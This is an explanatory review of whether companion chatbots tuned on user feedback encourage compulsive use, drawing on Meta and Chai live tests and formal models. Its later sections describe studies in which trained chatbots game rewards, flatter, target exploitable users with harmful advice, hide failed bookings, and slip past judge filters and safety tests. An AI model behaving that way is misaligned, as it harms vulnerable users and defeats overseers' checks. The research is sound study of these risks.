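# Do companion chatbots tuned on user feedback encourage compulsive use, and is it by design?

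## Companion chatbots, tuning on user feedback, and compulsive use

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also count when people use them for company. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report on a workshop organised by Stanford University and the AI company Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, similarly concluded that the risks come from the underlying language model and the design features, however the product is labelled.

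The companies that run these chatbots often tune them on user feedback. They can use a thumbs-up, a heart, a long conversation or a return visit the next day as hints about which replies people respond to, then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies like those. JCOTS describes an emerging consensus among scholars that design for maximum engagement (how much people use a product, in messages, minutes and sessions) is a policy concern. The specific fear is that the replies that win good reactions and long conversations also make a chatbot hard to stop using.

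### How common companion use is

Recent figures run from 4% of adults to about a third, and most of that gap comes from the wording of the question.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, and about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks down use by purpose, with 10% of adults using them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two, which would count twice anyone who does both. Younger people do more of this, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the figure for that age group in its title.

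Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much larger number, 27% of American adults who use the internet. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was to amuse or entertain themselves, which two thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those shares are roughly 5% and 2% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's 4%. When asked which chatbots they had used for any purpose, 83% of the group said ChatGPT and 8% said Character.AI. Studies of only the dedicated companion apps will therefore miss most of the people concerned.

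British figures show the same spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a survey of 2,028 people, of whom 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 31% of regular users went to chatbots for personal and emotional support, though that included asking for help with decisions. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) covers a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Fewer young people say they have been in a relationship with an AI character, 15% in a study reported by the television station KEYT.

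Perhaps a third of people in some groups have tried this, and about one adult in twenty-five does it in a stronger sense, which is around ten million people in the United States alone.

### How feedback changes a chatbot

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a heart. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company reads as a judgement, such as replying, staying longer or coming back the next day. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a heart "implicit", but it is explicit by the definition used here, because the user has to press and hold a message and pick the heart from a menu.

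Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe how the company tuned its general assistant, Meta AI. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, covers the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Together, the two papers show the whole tuning process.

The company cannot observe whether people are satisfied, so it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose the heart because it is easy to interpret, common enough to train on, and associated with retention, the share of users still active a set number of days after they started. A ten-point rise in a user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation. Someone who likes a chatbot from the start will probably both give hearts and come back, whatever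 the hearts indicate about the replies.

Next the company trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts the feedback a reply will get. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label: 1 if the user gave a heart, 0 if not. Real hearts are rare, about one per thousand messages, so the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. For each example the reward model outputs a probability *p* that a heart will follow, and training reduces the quantity

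loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the label. If the user did give a heart and the model had put the chance at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it had put the chance at 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and training shifts the model's numbers to shrink it. The finished model can score any reply, including replies that no user has ever seen. Nie and colleagues trained models of this type for several signals. One of them is implicit: whether the user writes again within ten minutes.

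The company can then use the scores in two ways. It can leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies each time, and show the user the one that scores highest. Or it can train the chatbot itself. Han and colleagues drew four candidate replies for each prompt, kept the best, and adjusted the chatbot to make replies like it more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three otherwise identical versions with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

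Meta trained its social characters on a more mixed set of signals. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. Predictions of user behaviour were secondary, and only two of them, for continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, helped select training examples. This complicates attempts to blame compulsive use on user feedback in particular, because a company can push a chatbot a long way toward engagement using the opinions of people it has hired.

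Tuning on any proxy risks reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Han and colleagues found that putting too much weight on hearts produced a chatbot that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. Repeated goodbyes are irritating, but they hardly encourage compulsive use. If the signal had been whether the user writes again within ten minutes, a goodbye would have been about the worst reply available. What the tuning encourages therefore depends heavily on which signal a company picks.

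Before releasing a new version, the company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the product. Han and colleagues compared their three versions this way, with at least a million prompts for each. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests. If the new version does well, the company releases it and uses people's conversations with it in the next round of tuning. Meta's character team went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025.

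A company can also use a reward model without training the chatbot on it. Han and colleagues took ten earlier models, none of them optimised directly for hearts, and scored their replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. A company can therefore use the score to hold back any model that is predicted to earn fewer hearts. The feedback then never changes the chatbot's internal settings, and it influences the chatbot's behaviour less than training would. But a company that builds many candidates and releases only the high scorers will still end up with a product that tends to earn more hearts, and it could truthfully deny having trained the chatbot on that feedback.

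### What counts as compulsive use

Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to control and that continues despite harm or against their own wishes. The term avoids the dispute over whether "addiction" is the right word. An example is a nurse who decides every evening to stop at eleven but is still typing at three, has missed two shifts because of it, and has deleted and reinstalled the app four times. Several other patterns of use look similar from the outside, especially to a company that sees only its usage logs.

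Heavy use refers only to the amount of use. A novelist may spend five hours a day trying out dialogue with a chatbot character and then stop when the book is done. About 4% of the American adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed use chatbots "almost constantly", but that figure doesn't measure how many of them would like to cut down. Enjoyment isn't a problem in itself either. Someone can thoroughly enjoy a role-play on Saturday and not think about it again until the next weekend. A habit is behavior that a cue triggers with little thought. A commuter may open the app at the bus stop because she always does, but look out of the window instead when her phone is dead.

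Attachment and emotional dependence are harder to tell apart. A widower who is fond of a character and would be sad to lose it is attached. In Elon's survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", which is consistent with attachment but doesn't establish dependence. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot in order to feel all right, and being distressed when it is unavailable. For example, a student cannot settle after a bad day until she has talked to it, and panics when the service goes down. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community of Character.AI users during outages and found many posts describing anxiety, restlessness and disrupted sleep. The reaction plainly exists, but we can't estimate how common it is from people who chose to post. Dependence can occur without compulsion. The student may talk to the chatbot for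 twenty minutes a day, have no trouble stopping, and not wish to change anything.

Wanting an experience, in the sense of being driven to seek it again, is different from liking it, although the two usually go together. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine left in the brain stopped seeking food but still made the facial expressions of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues. They went on to argue that addictive drugs can do the opposite, increasing craving while the pleasure stays flat or fades. Someone who opens a companion app for the tenth time in a day and gets little out of it wants to use it more than they like using it, whether or not chatbots act on the brain like drugs.

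A heart at least roughly indicates that the user liked a message. A reply within ten minutes might reflect pleasure, craving, a quarrel the user can't leave alone, or the chatbot having ended on a question. A reward model trained on that signal can't distinguish these cases because they are all labeled 1.

### Three links, and two questions

If some users of a companion chatbot tuned on user feedback find that they can't stop using it, the tuning is to blame only if it changed how the chatbot behaves, that behaviour changed how people use it, and the changed use became compulsive. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

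Whether tuning changes behaviour is the easiest question to test, at least inside a company, because it requires just two versions that differ only in their tuning. Han and colleagues had three such versions, and when they read the replies, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Researchers elsewhere can run similar comparisons with simulated users. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking deserve particular attention. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Relationship-seeking is replying as a friend or partner would, with claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Outsiders can measure both in a finished product, but they generally can't tell whether the behaviour came from user feedback, hired annotators or a written instruction to be warm.

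To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour changes how much people use it, someone has to randomly assign people to different versions. Companies do this with A/B tests, and academics with randomised trials. An A/B test of a tuned chatbot against an untuned one covers the first two links at once, but it can't show which of the changes made by tuning affected use. If people send more messages, the cause might be flattery or better replies. Separating these takes a trial that varies one behaviour at a time.

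The step from changed use to compulsive use is the hardest to study. Researchers have to ask people about control, distress and harm, which usage logs don't record. They also need time, since a person can hardly show a pattern of failed attempts to stop within a seven-day test. The best design would assign people at random to different chatbots and follow them for months. Surveys and chat logs can identify people who are already in trouble and describe them in detail, but it is hard to tell from these sources whether chatbot use caused the trouble or resulted from it. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gault reports that the researchers could not determine whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both. JCOTS surveyed the field in August 2026 and found little evidence of a general causal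 connection between design features and emotional harm, which it attributed partly to how new the technology is.

All of that concerns whether tuning on feedback leads to compulsive use, which is a separate question from whether anyone intends it to. Nie and colleagues state their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth", so Meta clearly wanted people to use its characters more. That is different from wanting people to be unable to stop, and there are several degrees of knowledge and indifference in between. Experiments on users cannot settle which of them applies, but internal product documents might, because they record a company's goals, metrics, experiments, warnings and launch decisions. The two questions can also have different answers, since a company could try to make people dependent and fail, or make them dependent without ever having checked.

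## Why training on feedback could breed dependence: theory and simulated users

Nobody at a company has to want dependent users for feedback training to produce them. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Feedback is only a proxy for whether a chatbot is doing someone good.
2. What people choose in the moment can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, so feedback can improve while the people giving it become worse off.
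3. A chatbot can change how people react to it. Training that rewards favourable reactions therefore also rewards changing people so that they react more favourably.
4. Ordinary training methods are good enough to find such strategies.

The Meta chatbot that kept signing off with love is already an example of a proxy diverging from what it was meant to measure. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that optimizing for engagement metrics can make sycophancy a lasting trait of companions, whether a training algorithm or a human designer does the optimizing. The other steps in the argument need more work.

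### One more message

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or she may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the host goes by how much she ate, he will refill the bowl either way.

Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos, but it carries over to a chat if each item is a message. It splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to the latest message, while a reflective self decides whether to open the app at all and has the preferences that count as the user's real ones. Four quantities matter:

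- *v* is the average value of a message to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each message, that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- *p*, which the authors call "moreishness", is the probability that a message hooks the impulsive self, so that she carries on regardless.

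The expected number of messages in a session, E[*T*], and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, E[*S*], are then

E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wanted, and the second covers the part after she was done but hadn't stopped. If E[*S*] would be negative, she never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

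Here is what happens with some invented numbers (*v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9) as the company makes its chatbot more moreish:

| Moreishness *p* | Messages per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only message counts would consider the rise from ten to thirty a success. It could also have lengthened sessions honestly, by giving her more reason to stay. With no moreishness and *q* raised to 0.95, she sends 20 messages and her benefit doubles to 40. The company couldn't distinguish those 20 messages from the 19 in the table by session length alone.

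Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy. A well-meaning company can therefore get users hooked if it believes that long sessions are a sign of happiness.

Long sessions aren't bad in themselves, though. The authors prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also show that the two can diverge when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less each time. An example would be a chatbot that takes forty messages to provide the comfort it could have given in ten.

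Moreishness also falls short of compulsive use. The messages she sends after she wanted to stop are a fair match for use against one's own wishes. But *p* doesn't depend on how much she has used the app before, so the model can't represent a craving that builds up over months. In formal models of addiction, as the paper points out, past consumption can change what a person gets from future consumption.

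### Won't unhappy users leave?

Probably the best reason to doubt that feedback training would go badly wrong for long is that people who regret their use can quit, and a company that depends on subscriptions or advertising can't afford to lose them.

The model already allows for quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest when the user's benefit has fallen to zero. If the company makes the product any more moreish, she quits "cold turkey". The risk of losing her therefore restrains the company only once she is getting nothing out of the product.

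Being able to quit protects people least when their alternatives are worst, because the company can then go further before they leave. Suppose that *W* in the example falls from 1 to 0.5 because the user has fewer friends to see in the evening. She will now put up with 60 messages instead of 30 before she quits.

The model also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how a session will go. Someone who opens the app every night expecting to send ten messages, but sends forty, may keep coming back long after it has started doing her more harm than good, because each time she thinks she will stop at ten.

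Leaving a companion can also be harder than leaving a video feed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who could have rebuilt a character on another service, "but it would not feel like the same companion". Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) could clearly explain the risks of their use but admitted that they were unable or unwilling to reduce them. Their most common worry was addictiveness. By contrast, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. These accounts show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is.

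Users who check a chatbot's answers may push the company toward sycophancy instead of disciplining it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a user who can check a chatbot's answers but doesn't know whether it is as accurate as advertised. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal strategy for the company involves some sycophancy, meaning that it shades answers toward what she already believed.

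*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also finds that optimising for engagement can leave users much worse off, but adds a more hopeful result. A platform that gives enough weight to the future can get close to the best possible outcome for users and for engagement at once, by mixing popular items with riskier ones that a user might love. Some of the conflict may therefore come from platforms focusing on the short term. But the paper considers a platform that learns users' tastes, and a companion chatbot can also change them.

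### When feedback rewards influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed. They write θ for a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allow an AI's actions to change it. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to an action *a* that takes the world from *s* to *s*′. If people give feedback as they go along, then training an AI to maximise total feedback means maximising

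*U* = Σ *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

where *H* is the horizon, the number of steps that the training takes into account. The small *t* under θ means that whoever the person has become by step *t* does the rating. An AI can raise the total by pleasing people as they are, or by turning them into people who are easier to please.

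In the paper's example, Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories. The first one the AI shows him earns a rating of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories therefore loses over one step, breaks even over two, and beats leaving him alone over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of simple cases. If an AI can earn a higher average rating after changing someone than it ever could without changing them, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon changes them.

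A companion chatbot might do something similar by telling a user that her friends don't really understand her. This could annoy her today but make her appreciate the chatbot much more in a month, when she sees her friends less. Dependence takes time to develop, so a company that trains on whether users are still active next month has more to gain from it than one that trains on the hearts users give to single replies.

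Optimizing over a short horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Having somebody other than the influenced person do the rating may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it may do nothing. Going by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, as when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user once endorsed and would otherwise have outgrown. Going by their final preferences permits anything they can be brought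 to approve of. Asking users may therefore fail to reveal dependence, because someone who has come to need a chatbot may sincerely be glad of it, even if the prospect would have horrified her a year earlier.

### What training amplifies

These results concern the best possible strategy, and real training often falls well short of that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model makes a particular behaviour more common. For any one prompt,

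change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(*g*, *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>) / *Z*

Here *g* is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *r* is the reward model's score, β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and *Z* is the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>. The covariance and the average are taken over the replies the chatbot would have given before this training. When β is small, the behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it score higher, on average, than replies that don't. A few replies with extremely high scores can outweigh that average when β is large. If the chatbot never showed the behaviour before this training, the training can't make it more common.

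A very similar formula holds when the company shows users the highest-scoring of several drafts instead of retraining the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with false beliefs. In their computational experiments, gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. The mathematics also applies to clinging, flattery or any other behaviour that someone can label.

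The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes the conversation so far, so the same training can make a behaviour rarer with one user and more common with another. Suppose that 10% of all users approve of a plain reply when they sign off for the night. Suppose also that a clinging reply, which begs them to stay, wins approval from only 8% of ordinary users but from 30% of a vulnerable group who make up 2% of the total.

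| Strategy | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cling to everyone | 0.98 × 8% + 0.02 × 30% | 8.44% |
| Plain replies for everyone | 10% in both groups | 10% |
| Cling only to the vulnerable | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% | 10.4% |

A chatbot that can't tell vulnerable users from ordinary ones gets more approval with plain replies than with clingy ones, unless more than about 9% of its users are vulnerable. If it can tell them apart, clinging to the vulnerable users raises its approval however few they are, even if it often misidentifies them. Clinging lowers approval by 2 percentage points with an ordinary user and raises it by 20 with a vulnerable one, so it still raises approval overall if the chatbot mistakes nine ordinary users for vulnerable ones for each vulnerable user it correctly identifies.

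A live test with around 90,000 users in each group would usually detect the overall gain of 0.4 points, and the company would see it as a small improvement.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces strategies like this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only replies marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so people don't have to compare two replies to the same message.

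In each round of training, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers then trained it on the highest-rated one-sixteenth of these conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

No human users took part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and another language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The rater was usually another copy of Llama, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini in one setting where Llama wasn't realistic enough. They had first asked directly for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the models were very bad at giving them sparingly.

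There were four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and likes being encouraged | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
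| Advice on actions | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, and has a good experience if they do | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question gives away a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

When every simulated user could be won over in these ways, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama, and problematic behaviour rose significantly in those models too.

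Not everyone would reward a therapist for this, so in therapy talk Williams and colleagues made only some of the users exploitable. They gave the chatbot background notes that described those users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the third row of the invented example, and it emerged from training without anyone instructing the chatbot to look for it.

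The notes may have made exploitable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users exploitable. When the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the opening messages were identical and it had to identify exploitable users from the conversation, it gave harmful replies to 75% of them and 20% of the others, and training still rewarded this inaccurate targeting.

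### Why the safeguards and tests fell short

A company would presumably try to prevent this, and Williams and colleagues tested two standard methods. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. This may be because generic examples of good conduct don't contradict a narrow lesson about how to treat one kind of user.

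They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They gave the judge a generic instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this subtler steering, although the researchers had explicitly told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

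Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training. For the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, the difference disappeared. General tests don't imitate the users who set off the behaviour, so they don't trigger it. Adding safety examples improved the scores but barely improved the chatbots' conduct in therapy conversations, which made the scores more misleading.

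The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, even when it was openly planning to manipulate them. This reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it can't settle whether a learned strategy counts as anyone's intention.

### What simulated users leave out

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn through training to identify and target exploitable people if their feedback rewards it. They don't measure how often real users' feedback rewards this behavior. The researchers wrote the instructions under which the simulated users approved of harmful replies, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail constantly or for risky choices to reliably turn out well.

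The larger gap in the evidence on dependence is that the conversations lasted only one or two turns and no user came back the next day, so the chatbot had no opportunity to learn how to make someone need it. Some of the users were overdependent from the start. Williams and colleagues did try horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than the short version. The prediction that longer horizons reward deeper influence has therefore not yet been properly tested.

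The study also didn't measure compulsive use, since its users were simulated by a language model, which can't lose sleep or break a resolution to cut back. It examined how tuning changes the chatbot's behaviour. Finding out how real people respond to that behaviour requires live tests like those run by Meta and the companion app Chai.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether real feedback can be exploited. It examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and flagged those in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting a break-up message. Flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their own values, and these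 users often expressed regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

This supports the idea that people reward some replies that are bad for them. However, the users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The comparison also doesn't cover replies that foster dependence.

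The same study then took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts for each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering users. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. So a chatbot need not absorb the full bias in users' ratings, and how much it absorbs depends largely on what else the company rewards.

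### Later work

Research since 2024 has mostly broadened the finding beyond thumbs-up ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models optimised to persuade, where the concern includes coercion as well as deception. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's replies. That study concerns sabotage rather than vulnerable users, but it adds to the evidence that a few people's ratings can shape a chatbot that everyone uses.

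*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned through repeated training on its own outputs even when the training material is benign, so misalignment may not require exploitable feedback. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on the reactions of simulated users who are merely encouraging and accept refusals without complaint.

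Several papers propose remedies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. A company could use the same approach against clinging if it had labelled that behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they do spend. In their model the difference is *p*/(1 − *p*), the unwanted part of the session, from which a company could work out how moreish its product is.

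*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback only after users have seen, in reality or in simulation, how things turned out. It argues that relying on immediate satisfaction can reward a chatbot for manipulating what people expect to happen. Hindsight suits a shopping assistant well, because the customer soon finds out whether the product was any good. With a companion chatbot, the outcome might take months to become clear, and by then a dependent user might still give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

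## What companies' own live tests found

Companies record whether real users come back the next day, which the simulated users in those experiments had no chance to do. Several companies have published live tests in which they tuned a chatbot on users' reactions and then measured how people responded.

This evidence has limits. Most of the researchers work for the companies concerned, which decide what to measure and what to publish. Most results are percentage changes without the underlying figures, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13 users in every hundred stay instead of 10, or 52 instead of 40. The evidence also leaves out some of the best-known companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, whose design and methods Nie and colleagues describe as opaque.

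### Tuning for longer conversations

On the Chai app, people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the app's chatbot more engaging by using signals already present in people's conversations.

The simplest signal was whether the user kept talking. In the version that worked best, the researchers labelled the last two replies in each conversation 0 and all the earlier ones 1, assuming that the last two had lost the user's interest. This assumption is crude, because people also stop for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving.

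They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of four drafts for each reply. The chatbot itself, a small model that Chai had trained on novels, stayed the same.

Even so, users sent 51% more messages per session when the chatbot had a reward model trained on 12 million examples than when it had none. The paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 70%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when Chai added a one-second delay.

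Chai cared about long conversations mainly because it expected them to bring people back. To check, it ran a thirty-day test on groups of new users, in which it compared reward models trained on different labels. One of the labels came from a button that users press when they want a different reply. The table shows the changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per session | Users retained at day 30 |
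|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These results don't fit well with the abstract's claim that longer conversations led to the retention gain of more than 30%. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention the least, by 12%, while the one that barely lengthened them raised it by 25%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the difference between 25% and 30% could be chance.

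I think the most natural explanation is that people press the button when they dislike a reply, so button presses are a better guide to quality than whether people keep typing.

That would be fairly reassuring, because it would suggest that much of the extra loyalty came from better replies rather than replies that made it hard to stop chatting. But on a companion app, a "better" reply may be a more affectionate or flattering one, and usage figures can't rule that out.

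Chai also tried training its reward model on star ratings, about 84% of which were the maximum of four stars. Training the model to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1%, which is within the margin of error, but training it to predict three or more lengthened them by 10%. This suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by being disagreeable. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that optimising for signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while optimising for signals based on users' sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer.

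### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's test of heart reactions is the clearest example of a signal that pulls away from long conversations. Han and colleagues got these results from their three versions of Meta AI:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from roughly 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. That result is statistically strong. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

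Alongside these gains, the helpfulness score from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Safety violations on a set of test prompts rose slightly, from 11.4% to about 12.8%.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which were also the uses where people had given hearts most often before. Companion users can therefore respond most to a general assistant tuned on a general signal, even if the company didn't target them.

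Both tuned versions said goodbye to those users more often than the untuned version did, and asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. This is surprising because the worry about feedback tuning is that it will produce a clingy chatbot. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation. The untuned version asked how the user was and offered to chat. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

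The explanation is that users tend to give a heart as a conversation ends. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the reward model counted it toward the last message. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, including when nobody was leaving.

Nie and colleagues found the same problem with thumbs-up reactions to Meta's characters. Users tended to give them at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common, and the researchers connected this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so the reward model learned to score wordy answers above questions. Partly for these reasons, the team didn't use reinforcement learning to optimise predicted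 reactions directly.

Han and colleagues reported how many hearts each version received in the live test, but not whether people talked for less time or came back less often, so we can't conclude that hearts are a safe signal. A warm goodbye might end one session but make the user more likely to return the next day.

### Tuning for return visits

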